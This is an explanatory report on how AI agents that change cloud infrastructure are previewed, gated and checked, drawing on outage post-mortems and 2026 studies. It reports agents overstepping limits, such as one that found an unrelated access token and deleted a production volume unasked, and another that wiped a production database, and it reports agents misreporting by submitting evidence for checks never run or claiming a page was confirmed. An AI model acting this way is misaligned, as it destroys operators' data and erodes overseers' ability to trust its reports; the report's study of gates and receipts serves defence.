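An agent can preview each step of a plan correctly and still miss what the steps do together. Suppose it lets the "reports" role write files to a bucket, then lets a deployment tool run scripts from that bucket. A policy simulator would return the intended result for each change. But if the deployment tool has administrator powers, anyone who takes over the "reports" role can now upload a script for the tool to run with those powers.

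*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that responds to an outage by opening a firewall, expanding a role, rolling back a service and exporting logs. A reviewer could reasonably approve each step, but together the steps could expose private data.

Running a new preview after each step might not help. In the bucket example, neither preview tests whether "reports" can gain administrator powers. To test that, the agent would have to add both changes to one copy of the configuration and check the final result.

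A plan can also stop halfway and leave the system in a state that nobody previewed. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a controller that checks an agent's whole plan before it starts, then checks each step again just before it runs. If a check fails, the controller stops the remaining steps and reports that the plan was partly completed. Somebody then has to decide whether to finish the plan or undo it.

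### Requests that the target can refuse

Kubernetes can reject a request based on an out-of-date object. Each object has a `resourceVersion`, which changes whenever the object does. Before the dry run of change (b), the agent can read the Deployment's version, and then include it in both the dry run and the real request:

```
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/reports/deployments/reports
Content-Type: application/strategic-merge-patch+json

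{"metadata": {"resourceVersion": "48213"},
 "spec": {"replicas": 6}}
```

If the agent's patch includes the version of the Deployment it previewed, and the Deployment has changed since then, the API server returns a conflict error and changes nothing. The server compares the versions and stores the object in a single operation, so no other edit to that object can happen between the two steps. If the agent leaves out the version, the server applies the patch to the current Deployment, even if it has changed since the preview.

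This check produces false alarms because the version also changes when Kubernetes updates the object's status, such as the number of ready pods. On a busy service, an agent might get several conflicts in a row without anyone having edited the configuration. A more precise option is a JSON patch, which can test a single field:

```
[{"op": "test",    "path": "/spec/replicas", "value": 3},
 {"op": "replace", "path": "/spec/replicas", "value": 6}]
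```

This request succeeds only if the Deployment still specifies three replicas. But both methods protect only one object. If somebody lowers the namespace's quota or deletes a ConfigMap that the pods need, the Deployment's version stays the same.

Terraform has a similar check for saved plans, but it compares the plan with the state file, not the cloud. According to an answer to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum, each new version of the state gets a higher serial number. The state also has a "lineage", an identifier that stays the same across versions. A saved plan contains both values, and Terraform refuses to apply it unless both match the latest state.

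In the example of the two firewall rules, this check would protect the service only if the engineer had deleted the narrow rule through Terraform, using the same state file. If the engineer had used AWS's web console, the state file would not have changed and Terraform would have accepted the agent's plan. The blog post *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) demonstrates this. Its author saved a plan to change a server's type from `t2.micro` to `t2.medium`, changed the server by hand to `t2.small`, and then applied the plan. Terraform made the server a `t2.medium`, because it doesn't refresh its record when it applies a saved plan.

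A saved plan therefore ensures that Terraform attempts the operations the reviewer approved, but not that those operations are still appropriate. An agent can reduce the risk by making a second plan just before applying the first and comparing the two. *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another thread on HashiCorp's forum, gives the commands for this. If the plans differ, the agent should ask for a new approval.

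According to the same thread, Terraform can reject a plan even when nothing important has changed, such as when somebody has only added an existing resource to the state. Applying a plan that changes the state also invalidates every other plan based on that state, so HashiCorp recommends having only one plan awaiting approval at a time. Agents that share a state file would have to take turns.

CloudFormation's drift-aware change sets catch console edits, but only those made before the preview. If the agent creates the change set at 10:00, a reviewer who approves it at 10:04 won't see an edit made at 10:02.

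### Using agents to find and repair drift

Manual changes cause another problem if nobody adds them to the infrastructure-as-code files. Terraform treats the files as correct, so its next update may undo an engineer's emergency fix. Yang and colleagues built a system called NSync that updates the files to match the live system:

1. It collects the cloud provider's log of API calls and discards those that only read data. In the largest test project, the log had an average of 3,736 entries, of which about eight changed anything.
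2. A language model labels what each remaining call did, such as creating or updating a resource. NSync then drops changes that cancel out, such as a server that somebody created and later deleted.
3. An agent edits the Terraform files and uses a read-only preview to check whether any differences remain.

Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five Terraform projects. NSync got at least one of three attempts right in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for a general agent using the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a single attempt, the rates were 80% and 49%. The single-attempt rates are more relevant to a production system, because a company using NSync would not have the correct answers that the researchers used to tell which attempts had succeeded.

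The general agent sometimes chose to fix the drift by applying the old files, which would have undone the engineer's change. NSync has the opposite weakness because it keeps every manual change. If an engineer opened a port for ten minutes of debugging and forgot to close it, NSync would add the open port to the permanent configuration. A person still needs to decide which changes to keep.

An agent can also be wrong about whether drift has occurred, because its tools may return bad data without an error. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks up a machine's address in an outdated list and contacts a different machine. The agent gets a normal reply and concludes that the intended machine is healthy. The RIVA system requires two different checks of each property before it reaches a conclusion. One agent designs and runs the checks, and another interprets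 the results.

Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a set of tasks about diagnosing faults in cloud services. When they made one of the tools return empty results, RIVA completed 50.0% of the tasks on average and a standard single agent completed 27.3%. With working tools, the rates were 43.8% and 28.0%. RIVA unexpectedly did better with a broken tool, most likely because the test was too small to measure such differences precisely. The tasks didn't involve comparing a live system with infrastructure-as-code files, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting drift.

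Requiring more checks can prevent an agent from finishing its task. When the researchers required three different checks of the same property, RIVA completed none of the tasks. AIOpsLab didn't offer enough ways to test the property, so RIVA kept searching until it ran out of steps.

### How language-model agents handle a changing system

Language-model agents are especially exposed to this problem because the model often takes several seconds to choose each action. Research on it is recent, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, found only two papers on time-of-check to time-of-use problems.

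The first was by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, who examined 66 office-type tasks, such as reading a calendar and then adding a meeting. In 56 of them, an early step read something that a later step assumed was unchanged. They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent produced.
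- Combining two tool calls into one cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of vulnerable runs fell from 12% to 8%. Combining the check and the action into one call was the most effective defence because it removed the model's reasoning step between them.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten web-browsing agents by changing each page after the agent had read it but before it acted. In one test, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. All ten agents bought the ticket. Three agents that selected buttons by their identity in the page's code, instead of their position on the screen, handled pop-ups and moving advertisements but failed when a price changed. An agent that changes cloud resources has the same weakness, because a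 security group's identifier ensures that the agent edits the right group but not that the group still contains the same rules.

Telling an agent to watch for changes made no measurable difference in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Newer models may be better at deciding to check again, but no model can detect an edit made after its last check.

An agent with up-to-date information can still take the wrong action if it follows an old plan. In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026), one agent wrote a plan and another carried it out after a requirement had changed. The plan was based on the original requirement in 28 runs, and in 15 of those the second agent had the new requirement but still took the wrong action from the old plan. When the researchers updated the second agent's information before it chose an action, it adapted in 28 of 30 tasks. But none of the tasks succeeded, because a third agent,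 which audited the work, was still using the old information. An approval gate could fail in the same way if it checked a new request against an old preview.

### Approvals that expire

He and Yu's design, the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, ties each approval to the evidence behind it. The agent has no credentials for changing the production system, so it has to submit a proposal, which goes through these steps:

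1. The system turns the proposal into a precise description of the change, including how to undo it.
2. It collects evidence, such as the current firewall rules and the incident ticket, and computes a digest of that evidence.
3. It estimates the risk of the change and decides who must approve it. A firewall change needs a panel of model reviewers and human approval.
4. The approvers sign both the change and the digest, so nobody can reuse their approval for another change or with other evidence.
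5. The system issues a certificate that expires after a set time.
6. A separate program, the *broker*, checks that the certificate is still valid and compares the evidence with the live system. If the differences are within the limits set by policy, it makes the change.

In the firewall example, the evidence from 10:00 would include both rules. At 10:05, the broker should detect that the narrow rule is missing and refuse to delete the broad one. The digest helps by proving that nobody has altered the evidence since the approval, but it can't show that the evidence was correct.

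He and Yu's test provides little evidence that the design would work in production. They ran 500 proposed changes five times each, all on one workstation. They simulated the changes to Kubernetes and cloud services and took the evidence from recorded or artificial data. The broker took a median of 0.15 milliseconds to check a certificate's signature and whether anyone had revoked it. The system admitted unsafe changes at a rate of 0.4%. He and Yu report no results for the comparison with the live system, so the test doesn't show whether the broker would have caught the engineer's edit.

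In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), each approval works only once, so an agent that retries after a lost reply can't make the same payment twice. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026), the system cancels an approval only if something it depended on changes. In their example, an agent approves an insurance payout of $4,800, below the $5,000 threshold for senior review. A new estimate of $7,200 arrives before the money is sent, so the system holds the payment. The old approval would stay cancelled even if the estimate returned to $4,800.

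Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after being granted. Their system stopped 14 of the actions in time and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. They compared it with a system designed never to recheck an approval, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but not how much they would help a real company.

### Why a recheck leaves a gap

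Rechecking just before the action makes a conflicting edit much less likely to go unnoticed. Suppose other people edit a security group once an hour on average, at random times. The probability of an edit between 10:00 and 10:05 is about 8%. Jiang and colleagues' recheck left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, in which the probability of an edit would be about 1 in 28,000.

The real risk is probably higher because edits tend to cluster. For example, an outage can prompt several engineers and agents to change the same settings within minutes. Some rechecks are also much slower than the one in the browser tests. Google's configuration analysis can take two minutes to pick up a change, so repeating it just before acting could still miss a recent edit.

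Another edit can arrive between the recheck and the action, however fast the recheck is. To close this gap, the target system has to check the condition and make the change in a single operation, as Kubernetes does with `resourceVersion`. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers should offer something similar, so that an agent could submit a click that takes effect only if the page still matches its description.

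AWS can enforce some conditions through permissions. For example, a policy that protects servers tagged `environment=production` works even if the agent's information is out of date, because AWS checks the tag when the request arrives. But EC2's request to delete a firewall rule has no option to proceed only if another rule still exists, so the agent can't add that safeguard to its 10:05 request.

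The company could instead send every change to the security group through one queue that checks and makes each change before starting the next. Bhadane and colleagues' design depends on a similar guarantee that no relevant change can arrive between the final check and the action. The queue works only if nobody can bypass it, but an engineer may need to during an outage, so the agent should open a new connection from "reports" to the database right after deleting the broad rule and be ready to restore the rule if the connection fails.

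## Why do changes that pass every check still cause outages?

A change can still cause an outage even if the preview was correct and the system stayed the same until the agent acted. Often the damage occurs in a part of the system that the preview didn't examine, such as another program that reads the changed data. In other cases, the change is applied to the wrong target or the check is faulty.

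Most of the evidence comes from post-mortems, the reports that operators publish after an outage. Companies rarely publish one for a change that a check stopped, so post-mortems can't show how many outages previews have prevented. Post-mortems also seldom list every check that ran, so deciding which preview could have detected the cause takes some inference.

### Software that relied on the old behaviour

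Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, a change to the permissions on one of its databases stopped most of that traffic. The company's chief executive, Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes the chain of events:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers started giving database users explicit access to some underlying tables that they could already use implicitly. As a result, those tables also began to appear when a user asked the database for a list of columns.
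2. Every five minutes, a program asked for the columns of one table. Its query named the table but not the database, so it now got the columns of the underlying tables as well.
3. The program used the columns to write a file listing the features of a request that Cloudflare's bot detector should examine. The file grew to more than 200 features, and Cloudflare's systems copied it to every machine in the network.
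4. The bot detector reserves memory for at most 200 features and normally uses about 60. The longer file made it fail.

The fault in the query was one missing condition:

```sql
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
-- missing:  AND database = 'default'
```

Prince says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. Either the file more than doubled or it already held more features than the detector was using.

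A permission simulator would have correctly passed this change. The users could already read the tables, and a replay of old requests would have shown that every query was allowed both before and after. But the query returned a different result after the change. Detecting that would have required comparing query results, or loading a newly generated file on one machine before the others received it.

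Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. But the file went to the whole network whichever part produced it, so the gradual rollout didn't limit the damage. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the network failed when the query ran on an updated part of the cluster and recovered when it ran on a part that hadn't been updated. For a while the engineers suspected an attack. They had most traffic flowing again by 14:30.

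Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also began with a change to data that another program read. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), that program was Service Control, which checks API requests against policies and quotas. On 29 May, Google added a feature to it and released the new version region by region. The release caused no problems because the new code would run only when somebody added a certain kind of policy. Two weeks later, somebody added one with blank fields, and it reached every region within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle the blank fields, so it crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

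The May release therefore tested everything except the new feature. Schema validation like Kubernetes' could have rejected the policy in June, but only if somebody had marked those fields as required. Service Control failed when it read the stored policy, so a dry run that stopped before storage would not have triggered the crash, but giving the policy to a test copy of Service Control would have.

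One of Google's remedies is to make Service Control "fail open", so that it lets requests through if one of its checks breaks. That is reasonable for quotas, where a short lapse does little harm. A gate that did the same for an agent's changes would let every change through whenever it was down, and Kubernetes' `Ignore` setting for webhooks carries the same risk.

A change can break a program that has no bug. Cloudflare's public service 1.1.1.1 looks up the addresses of websites. A change to the service accidentally altered the order of the records in its replies, and some programs could no longer use the replies. The standards are ambiguous about the order, so a validator that enforced them might well have accepted the new replies.

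### Commands that reached the wrong target

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called *prefixes*, and sometimes ask the company to remove one. Staff did this by hand until February 2026, when engineers automated it. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, print the request that the new cleanup task used to find the prefixes awaiting removal:

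```
GET /v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

In Cloudflare's February 20 outage, a task requested prefixes with the flag `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The server expected something like `pending_delete=true`, so it returned every prefix, and the task started deleting them all. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, notes that this differs from the familiar mistake of forgetting to limit a query, since the request did include the flag. An agent that sends Kubernetes `?dryRun` without `=All` makes almost the same error.

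The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes in the 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down, so people could no longer reach the services that used those prefixes.

The task had permission to delete prefixes, and each deletion was a valid request, so neither a permission check nor a schema check would have caught the problem. A printed list of what the task was about to delete would have helped, because anyone expecting the day's removal requests would have noticed 4,306 entries. Cloudflare now plans to check the scale of withdrawals while a change is running, and to halt changes that withdraw too many prefixes too quickly.

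Cloudflare had tested the new feature, but the tests covered a customer removing a prefix, not the task acting on its own. Tuber and Trumic also say that the mock data in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, was insufficient, but they don't explain how. Perhaps most of the test prefixes were awaiting deletion, in which case the correct and faulty requests would have returned nearly the same list.

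**PocketOS.** An AI agent hit the wrong target at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says that it was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a *volume*, the storage that held the production database. The hosting company was Railway, whose account is Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main event but not on everything else:

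| Statement | Who made it | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the volume with one API call, using a token it found | Crane and Abdelwahab | Both print the same command |
| Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything | Crane and Abdelwahab | Likely, but Railway probably learned it from Crane |
| The backups went with the volume | Crane, about 30 hours afterwards | Overtaken: Railway had separate backups and recovered the data |
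| Railway's tokens can't be limited to certain tasks | Crane | Disputed: Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious |
| The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent, when Crane asked it why | Impossible to verify |

The agent's statement, which Crane calls a confession, is the weakest evidence of the five. When a language model explains an earlier action, it writes new text based largely on the record of commands and instructions in its context, so the explanation isn't a record of what led to the command. It may still be right, and it fits the fact that the agent was working in staging.

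Neither account mentions a preview. A permission check would have correctly returned "allowed", because the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard had a suitable preview, which collected changes and showed the differences before applying them. The dashboard also waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. The agent used the API, which had neither protection, so the deletion ran immediately. Looking up which service used the volume would probably have revealed the mistake.

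### When the check is at fault

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's data centres lost contact with one another and with the rest of the internet. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the available capacity of the backbone, the network that links the data centres. The command took down every backbone connection. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but failed to because of a bug.

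Unlike the Cloudflare and Google cases, this one involved a check meant to catch the failure, and the check clearly missed it. It's hard to learn more because Facebook has never identified the command, the tool or the bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman referred the magazine to the original blog post.

Facebook's engineers apparently meant the command only to measure something. In July 2026, an AI agent reportedly erased a database with a command meant to preview a change.

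The command was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma manages the structure of databases, and this command prints the differences between two versions of a structure. One version can be a folder of *migrations*, the scripts that have changed the database. To work out the resulting structure, Prisma runs them all in a scratch database called the *shadow database*. If the user supplies the shadow database, Prisma empties it first. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns that using the same address for the main and shadow databases "might delete all the data in your database".

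*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a developer who gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's production database and let it fix problems by itself. The agent ran `migrate diff` with the production address as the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated migrations folder, so two tables missing from the folder disappeared completely. The site was a personal project, and its owner recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

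The story comes from the developer's own Reddit post, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) says "reportedly". The mechanism is certain, however, because Prisma documents it. Another developer, azarapersi, describes losing a live business's tables to the same command in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, and doesn't mention an agent. Antipov says the agent mistook production for a temporary environment, but it may simply have filled in a required option with the only address it had.

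Read-only credentials for the production database would have prevented this accident, because Prisma's attempt to empty the database would have failed. Telling the agent to run a preview before every change would not have prevented it, and might have caused it. A gate that treated commands called "diff" or "plan" as harmless would have allowed the command to run.

Prisma has since removed the shadow database from version 8. That version compares two recorded versions of the database structure without connecting to any database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) promotes version 8, but the design does rule out this mistake.

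### Damage that outlasts the mistake

The harm from these mistakes depended heavily on how quickly somebody could undo them. In Cloudflare's February outage, most affected customers had lost only the announcement that tells other networks where to send their traffic, and could switch it back on from the dashboard. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connect them to Cloudflare's products. Engineers had to send those settings to every machine again, and finished at 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after stopping the faulty task.

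Google's engineers identified the cause of the June outage within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Recovery in the large us-central1 region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Undoing the change didn't restore the earlier state, since by then every copy had to reload its data.

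A preview can list a deletion accurately without showing how long the repair would take. A Terraform plan, for example, counts a destroyed test server and a destroyed customer database as one deletion each. After agents destroyed their databases, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got the data back only because their hosting companies had copies that the customers didn't know about. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its API. That delay wouldn't have improved the agent's guess, but PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion the same afternoon.

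### Load, and six replicas of "reports"

A change can also fail because the system can't carry the resulting load. On 20 August 2026, planned maintenance on fibre-optic cables reduced capacity between Google's data centres in Oregon. According to Google Cloud (2026), automatic rerouting didn't spread the traffic properly over the remaining cables, and the congestion disrupted more than 20 services for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

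A reachability analyser would have been little help, since it tests whether a path is open, not how much traffic it can carry. A simulation that includes traffic, like Alibaba's Hoyan, comes closer to testing this, but it would have predicted no disruption if it assumed that the rerouting would work as designed.

The three changes to the "reports" service can fail in a similar way. Suppose the agent has previewed all of them and every result is good:

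- **(a)** The policy simulator returns "allowed" for reading the files in the storage bucket and for decrypting them.
- **(b)** The Kubernetes dry run accepts the new image and the increase from 3 to 6 replicas, and a scheduler simulation finds room for all six.
- **(c)** A forecast with the new firewall rule finds an open path from the service to the database on port 5432.

The database accepts at most 100 connections at a time. Each replica of "reports" opens connections as it needs them, up to 20. Before change (c), the firewall lets in only an administrator's machine, which uses up to 10 connections for backups and monitoring. The maximum demand then depends on which changes the agent makes:

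| Changes made | Replicas that can connect | Maximum demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) without (c) | 0 | 10 | Within the limit |
| (c) without (b) | 3 | 3 × 20 + 10 = 70 | Within the limit |
| (b) and (c) | 6 | 6 × 20 + 10 = 130 | 30 over the limit |

Either change alone keeps the database within its connection limit, but together they can exceed it. Previewing them together wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of the three tools counts connections. The number of replicas is set in the Deployment, the 20 connections per replica in the program's settings, and the limit of 100 in the database's settings.

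Tests after the change could also pass. If the agent deploys at 3 a.m., when each replica needs only 5 connections, the total is 40. All six pods become ready, and a test connection from one of them succeeds. At 9 a.m. each replica tries to use all 20, and the database starts refusing connections. Change (a) can make this happen sooner if the new version keeps a connection open while it reads a file from the bucket. The database refuses any connection requested after the limit is reached, so the administrator's backup may fail along with the reports.

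The calculation is easy once somebody thinks of it, but it has to cover the update as well as the final state. By default, Kubernetes can run two extra pods while it updates a Deployment of six. If the agent lowers the maximum to 13 connections per pod, six pods and the administrator need 88 connections, which is within the limit. Eight pods and the administrator need 114, so a busy update could still exhaust the limit. With a maximum of 11 per pod, they need 98, which fits even during the update.

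### Are these failures of previews or of engineering?

Other failures may seem more to blame for these outages than the previews. Google's program lacked basic error handling. Cloudflare's bot detector could have rejected the oversized file and kept using the old one. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it. Madden similarly argues that when agents wipe databases, the tools are at fault rather than the agents.

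The operators' remedies largely support this view. Cloudflare decided to check the files it generates as strictly as those users supply. Google promised to spread policy data gradually and keep new features off by default. Railway delayed its deletions. Nobody proposed a more accurate permission simulator, and it would not have helped, because the public accounts of these incidents don't mention any preview that gave a wrong answer.

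The argument doesn't fit every case, though. Facebook's audit tool was a check, and it failed to stop the command that caused the outage. A preview that printed the list of prefixes would probably have prevented Cloudflare's February outage.

Some of the practices that look careless had a purpose. Cloudflare distributes its bot file within minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, and Google copied quota policies around the world in seconds because the quotas apply worldwide. Google has now decided to give up some of that speed, but other companies will still accept the risk of fast rollouts, and an agent that changes their systems may not know which systems work this way.

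Companies with good engineers have this problem too. Cloudflare's February outage came three months after its worst since 2019, and the faulty cleanup task was part of the programme it had started to make its changes safer. The code had gone through review and testing, and had been in the code base for two weeks before its release. Cloudflare says it has since completed the programme.

It makes little difference to an agent whether the fault lies in the preview or in a program that another team wrote years ago. Before changing something, the agent can search the company's code and settings for whatever reads or depends on what it plans to change. Such a search could have found the query with the missing condition at Cloudflare, and it could find the limit of 100 connections for "reports". Agents are good at such searches, but they won't find customers' programs this way, like those that stopped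 working when 1.1.1.1 reordered its replies.

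## Do AI agents use previews well, and what can a gate rely on?

AI agents usually judge evidence well when someone gives it to them, but they often act before collecting it. A gate should therefore run the preview itself or take the result directly from the tool, rather than rely on the agent's summary.

To use a preview well, an agent has to choose one that checks the right thing, read the result correctly, and hold off on the change if evidence is missing. Change (a), which lets the "reports" service read files from a storage bucket, can require all three. The agent has to simulate permission to decrypt the files as well as to read them, recognise that an implicit deny may mean only that the simulation request left out a context value, and wait if the simulator is down.

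### How often agents act without the evidence

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeActBench, a set of 656 simulated tasks. Engineering and infrastructure account for 109 of them, and the rest cover areas such as refunds, legal filings and healthcare. In 86 tasks, the agent only judges whether a given action should go ahead. In the other 570, it has to look up the facts with tools and then either act or hold back.

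An action counts as supported only if the agent has already established every required fact about the right target. Reading the amount of one charge doesn't support a refund of another, even if the amounts are the same. A program does the scoring without a language model. People reviewed 300 of its decisions about whether the evidence supported an action and agreed with 295.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two *harnesses*, the programs that run a model and give it tools. The table shows each model's results in the harness associated with its family. The last three columns cover tasks that require exactly one action.

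| Model | Judged a given action correctly | Completed a one-action task | Acted too early, as a share of runs with an action | Succeeded when it acted after completing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
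| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

The agents were good at judging actions and carrying them out once they had the evidence. Most failures came from acting too soon. These figures don't measure how often agents caused harm, because an agent that skips a check may still take the right action.

The first two columns use different tasks, but the gap between them remained when three configurations handled the same 100 cases in both forms. The agents judged 95% to 99% of the actions correctly when they received the action and all the evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% of the tasks when they had to do everything themselves. In a separate test, agents received a specific action to judge but had to find the evidence, and the gap was much smaller, at 5 to 13 percentage points for most configurations. An agent may therefore investigate more carefully if a gate requires it to decide on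 one exact request.

The experiment most relevant to previews removed one decisive record from each of 43 tasks. DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen still acted in 66 of 129 runs, and in 65 of those 66 they had called the tool that should have returned the record. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe made no clear difference, as they still acted in 62 of 129 runs. Surprisingly, the number fell to 22 when the requester claimed to have checked the record already, perhaps because the claim conflicted with the missing record. The experiment didn't include Claude or GPT, and newer models may do better, but a gate shouldn't rely on an agent to stop when a dry run returns no result.

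In one of the infrastructure tasks, GPT-5.6 turned on diagnostic logging for a production service and then had to create a task to validate the change. In that request, it copied the new configuration's identifier correctly but entered a change number where the service's name belonged. The simulator rejected the request, so the logging change was in place without its validation task.

### Holding an action until its evidence is complete

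Software can enforce the waiting that agents often skip. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, describe a system called ECLoop that does this for agents that fix bugs:

1. A language model reads the bug report and the structure of the code, and lists what the agent should examine before it edits or submits anything. For example, it may have to read every function that calls the one it wants to change.
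2. ECLoop turns each item into a condition that a program can check, and drops any that it can't.
3. As the agent works, the program compares its commands and their output with the conditions. The agent's own claim to have checked something doesn't count.
4. If the agent proposes an edit too early, ECLoop holds it and lists the missing evidence.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests. In a simple harness, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 56.2% to 68.0% for GPT-5-mini and from 75.8% to 80.6% for MiniMax-M2.5. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the gains were 10.4 and 5.0 percentage points. Token use fell by 1.4% to 12.1% because the agents spent less time on unpromising fixes. For comparison, the researchers had each model review and revise its finished patch up to three times, which slightly lowered its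 success rate.

Holding the edit made a large difference. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system and 58 when ECLoop listed the missing evidence without holding the edit. It also solved 58 when an ordinary written summary replaced the structured conditions.

ECLoop releases an action after holding it three times, even if the evidence is still incomplete. The agents failed a few problems with ECLoop that they solved without it, and Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to such releases. Releasing the action is a reasonable compromise for a patch that somebody can test before using it. A gate for production changes should refuse the action or ask a person instead, because otherwise an agent could get any change through by proposing it four times.

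These gains may not carry over fully to infrastructure. ECLoop can work out from the code which functions call each other, but a company may have no complete record of which services depend on a database. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other fields would need their own definitions of evidence. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) point out that a coding agent can run a test suite to see whether its fix works. They argue that operations has no equivalent, since a gradual rollout shows a problem only after it has reached part of the live system.

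The principle is still easy to apply to routine changes. For the three changes to "reports", a company could write the conditions once:

| Change | Evidence to require before releasing it |
|---|---|
| (a) Read a storage bucket | The simulator allows both reading and decrypting for the service's role, and the policy grants nothing beyond a reference that a person wrote |
| (b) New image and six replicas | A server-side dry run of the exact request passes without warnings, and the image exists in the registry |
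| (c) Open the database port | A forecast finds a path from "reports" to the database and no new path from anywhere else |

Such a list covers only the problems somebody thought of. All three changes could meet these conditions and still exceed the database's connection limit.

### Why the gate should run the preview

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) reports that AI agents have submitted evidence for checks they never ran. An honest summary can also be wrong. In a test run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported seeing a flight reservation page it had never checked, then added two "confirmed" flights to a real calendar. A summary can leave out the part of a preview that matters, such as the warning in a successful Kubernetes dry run that the cluster will reject the pods.

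One remedy is for the *runtime*, the program that calls the tools, to sign a receipt for each call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes receipts that contain the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results and the time. If an agent claims that a tool returned five results and the receipt records three, a program detects the difference. It can also detect calls that the agent left out, such as when an agent runs three simulations and reports only the one that passed.

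A receipt proves what a tool returned, but not that the agent gave the tool the right inputs. If an agent runs a simulation with the wrong region, the receipt for "allowed" will be genuine, but the live request could still fail. A gate can avoid this by running the preview itself, using the target and settings from the request it is about to release. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends a similar division of work, in which the agent chooses an operation and fixed code identifies the target, validates the request and carries it out. It also warns that a script or a second agent must not be able to reach the resource by another route.

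Gorinevski went further in a system for managing AI-written software. A single tool runs the tests, fingerprints the test files and records the result, so an agent can't submit a result without running the tests. This safeguard still fails if the test program reports false results, and the evidence comes from one organisation using its own system. An infrastructure gate could similarly run the dry run itself and record the result.

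The gate also needs a rule for previews that fail to run. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which language models suggest checks and review the evidence, but only a fixed program can award a pass. If a check crashes or is unavailable, the program records it as "not verified". For change (b), this rule would stop the gate from approving a Deployment when the dry run found no problems only because a webhook had blocked it.

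### Checking a proposal against live dependencies

A gate can also collect evidence that no standard preview provides. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can't call AWS directly and instead submits a statement of what it wants to do. The system looks up the resource's dependencies in AWS Config, which records how AWS resources connect to one another, and reads current traffic from the load balancers. It then applies fixed rules to approve the proposal, reject it or refer it to a person. If the proposal is approved, the agent gets temporary credentials that allow only that action on that resource.

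In one simulated test, an agent proposed shutting down a server it believed was unused. OpenKedge rejected the proposal because other resources depended on the server. In another test, it stopped an agent from reducing a cluster's capacity at peak traffic. An IAM simulator could have correctly returned "allowed" in both cases.

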